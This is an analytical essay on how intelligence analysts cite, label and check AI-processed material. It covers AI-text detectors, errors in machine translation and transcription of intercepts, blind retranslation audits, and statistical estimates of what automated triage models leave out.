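Open-source material has its own citation standard, ICS 206-01, which ODNI signed on 2 December 2024 to replace an unpublished 2017 version. Federal News Network reports that the standard covers classification models and generative AI. It quotes Bob Wilkinson, who trains open-source analysts, as saying that the standard applies to all-source analysis as well as open-source reporting. It therefore applies to the kind of paper the cell reads, but only to the parts that rest on public or commercial material. The older directive still covers intercepts.

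An analyst who uses an AI tool's output as evidence must cite the tool much as they would any other source. According to Pangea Research, a site for open-source practitioners, the citation must be detailed enough for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. Zubic's checklist in *ICS 206–01* includes the tool's name, the model version and settings, the origin of the training data, and performance figures such as recall. Mason, in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, reproduces the standard's example for generative AI, which names the platform and gives the full prompt. With the prompt, the cell could see whether someone had asked for "a summary of the exercise", which presupposes that there was an exercise.

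The citation rules are less clear for machine translation. When a commercial provider passes on someone else's material, the citation should identify the original and any changes the provider made, and a machine translation seems to count as a change. ODNI's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) also directs agencies to make reasonable efforts to learn where the data they buy came from and how the seller generated it. If the agency's own software translated a newspaper article, an analyst might cite the article without mentioning the software. The standard's definition of AI is broad enough to cover a translation model, but published descriptions of the standard don't specify whether using one requires a citation.

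Ranking is the use of AI most likely to go unmentioned. An analyst who finds an article at the top of an AI-ranked search, reads it and cites it has given an accurate source, and could easily think that nothing more was required. Pangea Research advises private investigators to record the platform, its version and its filter settings when they rely on AI to flag damaging news stories. This is good practice, but the site has itself extended the standard to private work.

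The obligations are also lighter for less formal products. Pangea Research explains that a full assessment needs citations that describe source quality, while a curated product such as a daily media summary must identify its sources but need not describe them in the same depth. The invented cell's press summary would count as the second kind, even though a model chose and condensed everything in it.

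### What happens to a label when someone quotes it

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces American intelligence from imagery and maps, has adopted a label that gives more detail than "AI was used". Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a standard border for AI-generated products bearing the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). A matrix shows whether a machine did the exploitation (working out what the image shows) or the dissemination (sending the product to readers). Software fills in the label from information in the product. The agency has not released the template.

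A cell should treat the two entries differently. If a model counted the tanks, a person should recount them before the cell relies on the number. That isn't necessary if a machine only sent out a person's count, which is as reliable as the person who made it. Mixed work is harder to label, such as when an analyst accepts forty boxes that a model drew around vehicles, moves two of them and types up the result. Whitworth described the labelled products as entirely machine-made, and it isn't public how the agency would label this one.

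Labels are also easy to lose. Suppose a labelled report counts 34 tanks at a railhead, and another office writes that "imagery shows 34 tanks at the railhead". The border stays on the original product, but if the office has followed ICD 206, its endnote will lead readers back to that product and its label. A third office that quotes the second should cite the imagery report directly. If it cites the second office's paper instead, readers must retrieve two documents to find the label. Then someone prepares a less classified copy for a wider audience, and the directive allows them to alter the source notes or, if necessary, remove them. The machine's count now reads like an established fact. The cell can protect itself a little by putting the lineage into the sentence ("a model counted 34 tanks and nobody has recounted them"), which is more likely than a border to survive copying.

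The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill in Congress, would require some labels to name the AI system, the task it performed and someone who can answer questions about it. These labels would have to stay prominent for everyone who later handles the data on the intelligence community's systems. This is roughly what a lineage record needs, but the requirement covers only intelligence that could reasonably help to choose targets for lethal force. That might include imagery of the neighbour's brigades, but almost certainly not a press summary.

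For other intelligence, the bill only orders a study of whether agencies should identify information that an AI system generated or materially modified, and how to preserve that identification. It also asks ODNI to consider requiring logs of what AI agents do and the inputs they act on. But its definition of an agent excludes systems that only produce information for a person to act on, which would rule out most translation and summarisation tools. Another provision would require all-source reports to include a section explaining the analysts' methods, a natural place to disclose machine processing. But it exempts reports under 300 words and those written for the President's Daily Brief, which are among the most likely to reach a leader in a crisis.

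The committee reported the bill on 20 May 2026, and it went onto the Senate's calendar. Its provisions had no legal force at that stage, so anyone planning to rely on them should check whether Congress has since enacted them.

### Text that arrives without a label

Much of what reaches the cell will have no label and no log. A detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, can find some of the AI-written items but may miss others. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 unlabelled items are AI-written, and that the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the human-written ones (all invented figures). It flags 240 AI-written items and 14 human-written ones. That leaves 686 human-written items and 60 AI-written ones, so about 8% of the unflagged items are AI-written.

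That is a real improvement on 30%, but the cell still couldn't honestly call the pile human-written. The detector would have to catch about 98% of the AI-written items to bring their share below 1%. If light editing of those items cut the catch rate to 40%, they would make up 21% of the pile.

The reliability of a flag depends on how common AI-written text is among the items. In the example, 14 of the 254 flagged items are mistakes, or 6%. If just 50 of the 1,000 items were AI-written, the same detector would flag 40 of them along with 19 human-written ones, and about a third of its flags would be wrong.

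Early detectors fell well short of these invented rates. OpenAI reported that its own detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and withdrew it in July 2023 because of low accuracy. Applied to the same 1,000 items, it would have reduced the AI-written share only from 30% to 26%. Commercial detectors have improved, but good results on essays or product reviews may not carry over to military communiqués, which are short and formulaic whoever writes them. A service that wants to use a detector should test it on its own material, in the original language, and repeat the test when new models appear.

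If a detector reads a machine-translated English version of an article that a journalist wrote by hand, it may flag the machine's wording and lead the cell to distrust the journalist. A detector can also miss AI's influence entirely when an official reads an AI summary and types up its conclusions, because the resulting text is human-written.

Some AI developers and publishers mark content when they create it, which avoids guessing from style. One method attaches a cryptographically signed record of how a file was made and edited, so that later tampering can be detected. Another, watermarking, slightly biases a model's choice of words in a pattern that a matching program can detect. Copying text into a new document usually leaves the signed record behind, and translation or heavy rewriting can weaken a watermark. The neighbour's propagandists can also choose a model that adds no mark. A valid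 mark is therefore useful evidence that AI was involved, but its absence proves very little. Signed records should work better inside an intelligence service, which controls its own tools and can refuse output without one.

A detector is itself a model, and if it decides what the five analysts may read, it becomes another triage step that affects which evidence they see. In the example, it would have discarded 14 human-written items, one of which might have been a local newspaper's story about hospitals clearing their beds. The record-keeper can still use the detector to choose which items to trace first, as long as a flag alone never removes an item from the cell's reading.

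## Checking machine-translated and transcribed intercepts

The lineage record can show that a model transcribed the quartermaster's call, but someone still has to check whether the transcript is right. The five analysts can't tell by rereading the English, and most of them couldn't understand the recording.

### Why wrong text reads well

In many speech recognisers, an encoder turns the sound into numbers and a decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on the sound and the words it has already written. Neural translation works in a similar way, with a foreign sentence in place of the sound. On a clear line, the sound mostly determines what the decoder writes next. When a crackle hides a word, the decoder still writes something, and the earlier words make it favour whatever usually follows them.

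*Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) discusses two likely causes of invented text in recognisers built on language models: a weak connection to the audio, and the language model's existing word associations. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) cut that connection by bypassing the last stage of the encoder in two recognisers. Nearly every transcript changed, but into garbled or repetitive text. None of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent invention, so losing the audio is probably only part of the explanation.

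Older translation software often produced broken English, which put readers on guard. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, explain that neural systems write more fluently but are also more likely to produce text detached from the source. A reader who doesn't know the language can judge a translation only by how well it reads and how well it fits the rest of the document and what they know of the world, and the quartermaster's altered sentence passes all three tests.

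*A (Proposed) User Study on MT-Enabled Scanning* (Martindale, 2022) gives an example of how badly machine translation can distort a sentence. One machine version reads, "It's not so ridiculous, I'm looking forward to it more." A word-by-word rendering suggests that the writer was calling somebody's analysis very ridiculous and worthless, and didn't want to criticise it any further. The machine version reverses the insult, turns the refusal into eagerness and omits the analysis. A second machine version keeps the word "analysis" but also turns the refusal into a plan to do more. A reader who saw only the first version would take it for a friendly remark. Comparing the two would show the reader that something was wrong, but not what.

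Names are prone to mistranslation because many are also ordinary words. In another of Martindale's examples, a speaker has to brief a general about a project called HIGH NOON, and the faulty translation is about wanting lunch at noon. An analyst looking for the project would have no reason to keep that message.

Even an accurate translation can miss the meaning of slang and code words. Hamas operatives often used "batikh", the Arabic for watermelon, to mean a bomb, according to a Washington Post investigation of Israeli military AI. The AI system couldn't distinguish those calls from calls about fruit. A literal translation can also misrepresent a speaker's attitude when the speaker is being polite. *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs*, from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, gives the example of Persian sellers who call their own goods worthless out of courtesy.

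Invented passages are sometimes easy to find because they make a transcript far too long. Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026), in *Sada-ASR*, ran Whisper, a widely used OpenAI speech recogniser, on 53,597 clips of Arabic. For 131 clips, about one in 400, the transcript was more than 50 words long and more than five times the length of what the speaker had said. Comparing transcript length with clip duration would catch most of these, but it wouldn't catch an invented sentence of normal length.

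### Twenty-six analysts and sixty-one comments

Martindale and Carpuat ran the most relevant published experiment. They recruited 26 analysts at a US intelligence agency who had at least three months' experience of sorting foreign text through machine translation and knew little or no Persian. The analysts read machine translations of 61 Persian comments from Iranian news sites, about either the war in Ukraine or the armed groups Hezbollah and Islamic State. They marked each comment as relevant or "nothing to report", said whom it concerned and whether it was favourable, and rated their confidence. Two Persian linguists had already worked out the right answers from the originals and judged 32 of the comments relevant.

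Twelve analysts saw one neural translation of each comment, and 14 saw two, from systems trained on different data. For half the work, all of them also had a translation from Motrans, an old rule-based system that translates word by word from dictionaries. Its output reads badly, but every word comes from particular words in the source, so Motrans can't invent a passage or silently drop one.

With one neural translation, the analysts were most accurate at identifying whom a comment concerned (nearly 80%) and least accurate at judging whether it was favourable (70.5%). Their accuracy on sentiment was only modestly higher when the translation conveyed at least the gist (72.5%) than when it was poor (67.7%). Short, informal comments with little context are evidently hard to interpret even when the English is decent.

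Extra translations made the analysts better at judging relevance. The last column applies the measured effects to an imaginary analyst who starts with odds of three to one, or 75%.

| Added to one neural translation | Change in the odds of judging relevance correctly | 95% confidence interval | Imaginary analyst's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second neural translation | × 2.26 | 1.37–3.74 | 87% |
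| Rule-based translation | × 1.52 | 1.02–2.26 | 82% |
| Both | × 1.77 | – | 84% |

The rule-based version also helped analysts identify who a comment was about, and several used it to look for keywords. Neither addition reliably improved their judgement of sentiment. That may be the most important result for the invented cell, which needs to know whether an officer is boasting, complaining or joking.

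The gain from a second translation would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic, because the researchers deliberately chose threads in which the first system's translation was misleading and another system's was better. In the larger collection of 556 comments from which they drew the test, the linguists rated 49% of one neural system's translations and 41% of the other's as potentially misleading. All the systems predate language models, which the researchers left for later work to test, so those rates shouldn't be applied to the systems of late 2026.

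The analysts' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, even though they couldn't read the originals. A service could therefore ask its analysts to record how sure they are of each judgement, and send the messages they are unsure about to a linguist first.

### What the translator never receives

To guard against bad machine translation, the agencies have a person who knows the language translate a message before anyone reports it. Martindale and Carpuat recommend keeping that rule. In 2022 Martindale described reporting straight from machine output as "not currently acceptable but tempting", because it would let an agency get through more material and the text often looks good enough.

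But the rule applies only to messages that reach a translator, and an analyst chooses those by reading machine output. Suppose an analyst scans 1,000 machine-translated messages, 50 of them relevant, and correctly judges 80% of the relevant messages and 80% of the irrelevant ones (these figures are invented). The analyst sends on 40 relevant messages and 190 irrelevant ones. The linguists translate all 230 perfectly, so every quotation in the report is accurate. But the analyst marks the other ten relevant messages "nothing to report", so no linguist sees them.

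The machine's errors now affect which messages people select, rather than altering the messages' content. These errors are harder to find, because a message's lineage record can truthfully list it as "selected and translated by a person" even though the person who selected it was reading a machine translation. The entry should include which version they read. If the cell and the main staff both work from the same 230 translations, they share the same ten gaps, however good their linguists are.

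An agency also gets much better feedback about irrelevant messages that analysts pass on than about relevant ones they hold back. A linguist who wastes time on an irrelevant message may complain, but can't complain about a relevant message they never saw. Analysts who hear only the complaints may well become stricter about what they pass on, and so hold back more relevant messages.

Intelligence agencies have used machine translation for more than twenty years, and their reliance on it can rise steeply in a crisis because they can't add linguists fast enough. The NSA's internal newsletter article *Machine Translation Success Story* (2003) records that the agency's translation centre ran more than 11,000 documents through its software in March 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq, compared with the usual 3,000.

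### A checker who missed the mistake

Evidence from real operations comes mainly from Israel. *AP exposes Big Tech AI systems' direct role in warfare* (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, 2025) reports that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI rose steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance, according to the report. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press they had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect translations from Arabic into Hebrew.

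In one case, the machine mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade, and the person verifying the translation didn't notice at first. The mistake could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists. The officer, who was there by chance, caught it.

The same officer described a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", which the system had attached to several people's profiles as the only incriminating evidence. The spreadsheet listed at least 1,000 school students sitting exams. The error may have been in the interpretation, since "finals" could be a correct translation.

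The military replied that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any phone conversation translated from Arabic and any intelligence used to identify a target, and that AI tools make its intelligence more accurate. These statements are compatible with the anonymous officer's account, in which a checker was present and still missed the error. Hearing the original audio took an extra step, and people under pressure to find targets quickly have a reason to skip it. One officer's account can't show how often such mistakes happen, but it does show that requiring a check gives less protection than it seems to if the checker starts from the machine's version.

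Two former senior military leaders told The Washington Post that an internal audit found some Arabic-language systems failed to understand key slang words and phrases. The reports that reached senior commanders didn't show which findings came from people and which came from software. One former official doubted that even the person preparing a report knew the difference.

### How good the systems are now

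The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which adds up the words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, then divides the total by the number of words spoken. On clean read speech, the best systems have rates of 1–3%, according to *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025). Intercepted calls are very different. The same paper cites a model that averaged 6.5% on a standard set of tests but 16.9% on spontaneous telephone conversations. It also cites rates of 20–50% where several people talk, sometimes at once, at varying distances from the microphone.

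Arabic speech has been tested often lately, and the results depend heavily on who is talking. Khaled and colleagues tested twelve current systems in October 2026, one of which their employer sells. *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of speakers of 17 dialects describing pictures, and *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses spontaneous speech from recent online videos.

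| Test | Kind of speech | Lowest word error rate of any system |
|---|---|---|
| Khaled and colleagues | Standard Arabic | 5.6% |
| Khaled and colleagues | Syrian | 20.0% |
| Khaled and colleagues | Lebanese | 23.1% |
| Tu and colleagues | Read Arabic | 7.2% |
| Tu and colleagues | Syrian | 13.8% |
| Tu and colleagues | Iraqi | 28.5% |
| Tu and colleagues | Moroccan | 51.3% |
| Ghahroodi and colleagues | Iraqi and Ahwazi (south-western Iran) | 28.3% |
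| Ghahroodi and colleagues | All 17 dialects | 34.9% |

Transcription can be even worse for languages with little recorded speech. For Bambara, spoken mainly in Mali, *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports a best rate of 47.5%, on material easier than everyday conversation.

A dialect's name is a poor guide to the error rate a service should expect. *Arab Voices* (2026) reports a lowest error rate of 11% on one collection of Syrian speech and 48% on another, from Damascus. Spontaneous speech is sometimes easier to transcribe than read speech. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) found that some models did better on it in Swahili and Kinyarwanda, probably because they had trained on similar recordings. A service can't count on a model having trained on recordings similar to intercepted military calls.

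Some of the measured errors are harmless. Dialectal Arabic has no standard spelling, and Khaled and colleagues attribute much of their system's poor score on Lebanese to its writing Lebanese words in their standard Arabic forms. Still, if errors fell at random, a twelve-word sentence would have about a 7% chance of having every word right at an error rate of 20%, and a 48% chance at 6%. Real errors cluster, so more sentences will be fully correct than these figures suggest, but those with errors will have more of them.

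The word error rate also gives every word the same weight, so losing the quartermaster's "not" counts as much as losing an "um". AfriVox-v2 partly addresses this by reporting separate rates for utterances that contain names or numbers. Martindale points out that a wrong number does no harm when an analyst is only sorting messages, but does a great deal when someone writes a report from them.

### Would better translation remove the problem?

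Some people have long expected machine translation to reduce the need for human translators. In 2021, IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, announced that its programme for searching foreign speech and text in English had left the need for human translation "substantially waning". Machine translation has improved a great deal since then, especially between widely used languages, and the case for this view is strong.

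In the earlier worked example, the shared input was wrong 10% of the time, and 13% of the two channels' agreements were mistaken. If better systems cut the input's error rate to 1% and nothing else changes, only 2.4% of agreements are mistaken. The error correlation falls from 0.47 to 0.08, so the two channels would be nearly independent even without quarantine.

The usual objection is that people stop looking for errors when errors become rare. This is plausible, but it matters less than it seems to if the improvement is large. Suppose readers used to catch half of the errors in a feed with a 10% error rate, so that 5% of messages misled them. If the rate falls to 1%, at most 1% can mislead them, even if they never catch another error. The objection is stronger when the improvement is modest. With a 6% error rate and readers who catch only a tenth of the errors, 5.4% of messages would mislead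 them, slightly more than before. (All these rates are invented.)

A more serious problem is that a low average error rate may hide a high rate on the messages that matter. Errors persist longest with dialect, poor connections, new names and private slang, and the calls of an army preparing a surprise attack may well involve all four. People who think somebody is listening also choose code words so that outsiders will misunderstand them. A system could translate 99% of a country's calls correctly and still fail on most calls between the few officers who know the plan.

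So a service needs to know the error rate on its own material, and published tests can't supply it.

### Blind retranslation

The most direct way to measure it is to have linguists retranslate a random sample of the original messages without seeing the machine's version. The Israeli audit is the closest publicly known equivalent, but neither its method nor its error rates are public. The procedure below is therefore a proposal that borrows from related work.

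1. **Draw the sample at random.** It should include messages the cell relied on, messages it received but didn't use, and messages that an analyst marked "nothing to report" after reading a machine translation. Messages that a model ranked too low for anyone to read need a separate check.
2. **Give the linguist the recording.** A linguist who starts from the machine's transcript will translate the quartermaster's missing "not" faithfully. The linguist also shouldn't see the machine translation, the analyst's notes or the current assessment.
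3. **Repeat some calls.** Khaled and colleagues slipped duplicate clips into their human transcribers' queues without telling them, to see how consistently different people transcribed the same audio. A service can do the same with its linguists.
4. **Compare the versions without labels.** An analyst who knows the current intelligence questions sees two English texts in random order and doesn't know which is the machine's. The analyst decides whether the difference would change an answer to any of those questions, or the decision to pass the message on.
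5. **Settle the important differences.** A second linguist listens to the recording and decides which version is right, since the first linguist may have misheard.

The fourth step makes the result useful because one differing word, like the quartermaster's "not", can reverse the conclusion, while half the words in a long conversation about lunch could differ without changing it. Scorers will disagree about borderline cases, as Martindale and Carpuat's two linguists often did when they rated translation quality, so a second person should score at least some of the pairs.

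Suppose the service checks 200 calls and finds six in which the machine's error would have changed a judgement. The estimated rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. In the worked example, that range would put mistaken agreements between 2.4% and 8.4%. If the service found no such errors in 200 calls, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 5% if it had checked only 60.

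The duplicates show how much of this the machine caused. If two linguists differ in important ways on the same call almost as often as the machine and a linguist do, the recordings are probably hard for anyone to follow. People also sometimes alter translations on purpose. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, local interpreters in the Vietnam War changed what they translated to avoid upsetting their American employers.

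A random sample measures the error rate, but it probably won't include the one call that this week's judgement depends on. The cell should have a linguist retranslate that call as well before the paper goes out. It should leave the call out of the error rate because it wasn't chosen at random.

Running a second translation system is a cheaper way to decide what else to check, and Martindale and Carpuat's results support this approach. A call on which the two systems disagree is a good candidate for a linguist to review. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the translation is right, since different companies' models often make the same mistakes and both may be translating the same faulty transcript.

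The check needs linguists, though fewer than translating everything would. If a call takes half an hour to translate, one linguist working five hours a week could translate a sample of 200 calls in 20 weeks. Services may struggle to spare even that much time in a less common language. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that in 2016 fewer than 500 people across Britain's three armed services had professional working proficiency in a foreign language. In the United States, only three of the army's eight active-duty special operations formations met their language target as of 2023. In 2025, US officials announced possible reforms that included "significant" cuts at the military's main language school. These figures leave out the civilian agencies, but they don't suggest a large reserve of linguists.

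Israel has tried relying on fewer linguists. According to the Washington Post, Yossi Sariel, who later commanded its signals intelligence unit, wrote that AI could replace 80% of foreign-language analysts within five years. The unit cut Arabic specialists as it reorganised around engineers. In 2025 the head of the Intelligence Corps' language school said the war in Gaza had shown how wrong it was to believe technology could replace people in language work. The military now intends to recruit more linguists.

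## Checking what automated triage has left out

If the cell doubts a translation, a linguist can go back to the recording. But nobody in the cell knows about the hospital calls that the triage model scored low, so nobody will think to check them. To find such calls, somebody has to search the set-aside material without knowing whether it contains anything useful.

### Scores, cut-offs and queues

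A triage model scores each message by how likely it is to be relevant. Developers can train one on thousands of past messages that analysts marked relevant or irrelevant, adjusting the model until its scores match the marks. Staff can instead give a language model a written description of what the service wants and have it judge each message against that description.

Someone then has to turn the scores into a reading list. With a fixed cut-off, every message above a certain score goes to an analyst, so there is more to read on busy days. With a queue, the analyst reads from the top until time runs out, so the effective cut-off rises with the traffic, and analysts can miss more in a crisis even if the model hasn't changed. For example, the quartermaster's call ranked 31st out of 40,000. If the mobilisation doubled the traffic without changing its mix, the same call would rank about 62nd,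 and a cell that reads sixty messages would not reach it.

Lowering the cut-off catches more relevant messages but adds irrelevant ones. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) measured this trade-off in systematic reviews, which try to gather all the research on a question. They combined several models' votes on the titles and abstracts of papers. When the combination caught every relevant paper in their test, only 27.5% of the papers it passed were relevant. Accepting 98% recall raised that share to 41%, so finding the last 2% of relevant papers meant reading about 50% more papers.

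Whoever sets the triage cut-off decides how much the service will miss. Edmondson argues that analysts' professional methods must account for the selection effects in their digital tools. A cell could start by finding out who chose its cut-off and why.

### From past choices to future collection

Learning from analysts' choices is an old idea. *For Media Mining, the Future is Now! (conclusion)*, an early internal NSA article that The Intercept published in 2015, describes a tool then under development called Intelligence Value Estimation. The tool was meant to use analysts' past behaviour to predict which intercepts they would want, much as shopping sites predict what customers will buy. Each morning, analysts would find the five best intercepts for transcription at the top of the queue. The article also anticipated that the agency could collect far more without burdening analysts, since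 one person could sort through millions of intercepts a day. It doesn't show whether the agency ever used the tool.

Automated triage can reinforce its own omissions. If it filters out hospital calls, nobody reads them or marks any as relevant, so the next version of the model has no example of a hospital call that mattered. The problem gets worse if developers record unread messages as "irrelevant" instead of "unknown".

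The omission can then spread to collection. A manager with too few receivers will sensibly stop recording lines that yield nothing. If six months of hospital calls have produced no reports, the manager might drop those lines, and a search of the set-aside pile couldn't find any later calls because they were never recorded. It isn't publicly known whether the NSA lets models influence targeting in this way. In a 2024 records request, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote only that the agency "may" use AI tools to select new surveillance targets.

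The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is more open about its plans for imagery. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, its Maven programme uses computer vision to detect and identify objects in images and video, and directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity. The agency wants analysts to give the models more feedback, and plans a service that will continuously offer options to the people who task satellites. If Maven's detections shape those options, satellites might photograph a road less often after the model overlooks lorries there. The agency also intends to search for unknown behaviour in unknown places, which could counteract this, but it hasn't published results.

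The NSA's recent statements concentrate on speed and on checking what models produce. David Imbordino, the cybersecurity chief who spoke in September 2026 about triaging more data, also said that tasks taking days or weeks would get "much faster", Defense One reports, though he may not have been describing how the agency sorts foreign phone calls. Speaking about compliance with the law, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models "are putting out", according to ExecutiveGov. Checking triage this way would leave a large gap, because a person can review every message a model passes and learn nothing about those it held back.

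### What 3,000 clean readings show

Suppose a service collects 100,000 messages, 500 of them relevant (the figures are invented). The model passes 5,000 messages, including 400 of the relevant ones. Its recall, the share of relevant messages it passes, is 80%. The other 100 relevant messages are among the 95,000 it set aside, so the elusion rate, the share of set-aside messages that are relevant, is about 0.1%.

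The elusion rate of 0.1% is misleadingly low, because the model has missed a fifth of what the service wanted. Accuracy is even more misleading, since a model that set aside all 100,000 messages would classify 99.5% of them correctly. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) cites a case in which a model screened 4,496 papers with 96% accuracy but found none of the 172 relevant ones.

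In practice the service knows about only 400 of the 500 relevant messages, the ones analysts found by reading what the model passed. To estimate how many the model missed, people have to read a random sample of the messages it set aside.

Say they read 3,000 messages and find nothing relevant. If a share p of the pile is relevant, the chance of finding nothing relevant in n randomly chosen messages is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After reading n messages and finding nothing relevant, the service can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors use it to judge how risky a treatment could still be when no patient in a trial was harmed.

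With 3,000 readings, the limit is 0.1%, or 95 of the 95,000 messages. Recall is then probably above 400/(400 + 95), or about 81%. To show that recall is at least 95%, the service must rule out more than 21 missed messages, or 0.022% of the 95,000. That takes about 13,500 clean readings.

| Random set-aside messages read, with no hits | Relevant messages the model could still have missed | Recall is probably above |
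|---|---|---|
| 500 | 570 | 41% |
| 3,000 | 95 | 81% |
| 6,000 | 48 | 89% |
| 13,500 | 21 | 95% |

*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites earlier research in which people took about 89 seconds to screen a paper. At that speed, 13,500 readings would take 334 hours, more than eight working weeks for one person.

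If a model had missed 100 messages, a sample of 3,000 would seldom contain none of them. Readers would typically find about three, giving an estimated recall of 81%, with a plausible range of 59% to 95%.

The calculation also assumes that readers recognise relevant messages. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of legal-discovery specialists, warns that reviewers may be biased when they know that every document they see has already been rejected. If readers would notice only half of the relevant messages, 3,000 clean readings show a recall of about 68% at best. The service can reduce this bias by mixing in messages that the model passed, without telling readers which are which. Linguists should also work from the originals where they can, because a bad machine translation may have caused a message's low score.

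Even a well-run random sample will probably miss a small but important group. If ten of the 100 missed messages are hospital calls, a sample of 3,000 has only a 27% chance of containing any of those ten. An analyst who suspects that hospitals matter should ask for all the hospital calls.

Testers can also plant realistic, relevant messages and count how many the model passes. This takes much less work, because they spend no time on irrelevant messages. If the model passes all of 60 planted messages, the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 95% on its recall for messages of that kind. But anyone who had thought of the hospital calls could have asked for them directly, and testers can't plant a kind of message they haven't thought of.

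### Recall in fields that publish it

No intelligence agency appears to have published the recall of its triage. Researchers who screen papers for systematic reviews do publish recall figures, which vary widely. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports on three models that screened titles and abstracts for five medical reviews, using instructions refined to favour recall. Two of them found at least 90% of the relevant studies in every review, and the third found between 77% and 89%. Some of the reviews had very few relevant studies, and one had only 20. Finding all 20 would show only that a model's recall is probably above about 86%.

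*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam et al., 2026) tested 515 instructions on older open models. On average, the models kept 84% of the relevant papers, but they also kept nearly two-thirds of the irrelevant ones.

Huotala and colleagues found much lower recall in software engineering. They tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a sample of papers from 24 reviews, and the models missed between 52% and 67% of the relevant ones. Seven older models missed 49% on average. The newer models were more selective, so they missed more relevant papers, but a larger share of what they passed was relevant. Some of the misses are due to the task, because a title and abstract don't always contain what a reviewer needs to apply the criteria.

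The topic affected recall more than the model did. When Huotala and colleagues pooled nine models' results on the full set of 34,528 papers, the share of relevant papers missed ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another. An agency that measured 90% recall on last year's questions can't assume the same recall on this year's.

The nine models also tended to make the same decisions, with an agreement score of 0.83, where 1 means complete agreement. Much of this agreement may come from obvious rejections, since 88% of the papers were irrelevant, so the score doesn't prove that the models missed the same papers. But it gives little reason to expect a second model to recover what the first one discards.

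Zabaleta and Lin audited the papers their models rejected, as an intelligence service would need to do. They chose a combination of models that had perfect recall on their test set and ran it on 40,981 further papers, of which it rejected 36,816. The researchers read 500 of the rejected papers at random and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.4%, which they describe as low. At that rate, the combination missed about 147 relevant papers. It had found 1,767, so its recall was probably nearer 92% than 100%, with a plausible range of roughly 77% to 99%. The perfect score on the test set was not strong evidence, because the set contained at most 52 relevant papers.

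Legal document review has similar difficulties. Lawyers who tried a commercial generative AI tool on 1,600 documents from a past case measured a recall of more than 80%. Legal IT Insider's *Gen AI TAR* describes another study that relied on a single expert, who read 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant. With only 73 relevant documents, a measured recall of 90% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that a second expert would have marked different documents.

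In court, unlike in the cell, an opponent has a reason to ask what the search missed. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) attributes LinkedIn's success in defending its AI review to the process around the tool, including sampling and validation. It also explains that a party who wants to audit the other side's results must first give concrete grounds. This would be a bad rule for the cell, which can't give concrete grounds for suspecting that triage left out calls it doesn't know exist. The cell should have a standing right to sample the calls that triage set aside.

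Intelligence triage may do worse than these figures. Scientists write abstracts so that others will find their papers, whereas officers planning an attack try to sound ordinary. Intercepts are often short and badly transcribed. Relevance also changes as events unfold, so a call about blood supplies that was irrelevant in March may be vital in June.

On the other hand, a large operation leaves many traces, and a service doesn't need them all. If an attack produces four revealing messages and the model has an independent 80% chance of passing each, at least one will get through 99.8% of the time. A recall of 80% is therefore adequate for many questions. It is not adequate when the misses are correlated, for example when all four messages come from hospitals and the model gives every hospital message a low score.

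### Signs that were never relevant before

A dissenting cell is most useful when the situation has changed and the main staff haven't noticed. The evidence of that change may well be of a kind that used to be irrelevant, and a filter trained on past relevance will tend to discard it. If the service recorded 10,000 hospital calls in peacetime and none mattered, a model that scores the next one near zero for relevance has learned correctly from its examples. But the cell then won't read the material that might have led it to disagree.

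This argument is strong against a model trained only on past labels, though unfamiliar messages won't always score low. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, which covers NSA research on automated sorting, quotes an expert who says algorithms behave "in unpredictable ways" on data unlike their training data. An unfamiliar message might therefore score high by chance, but a service can't rely on that.

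The argument is weaker against a language model working from written instructions. Such a model was trained on a lot of writing about war and may recognise cleared hospital beds as preparation for casualties, even if no analyst has marked such a call. Staff can also tell it to look for medical preparations. Zabaleta and Lin found that spelling out what to include and exclude gave a 29% improvement in a combined score that favours recall. But when Huotala and colleagues clarified the wording of the criteria for seven reviews, recall rose only slightly, so better instructions probably won't solve the whole problem.

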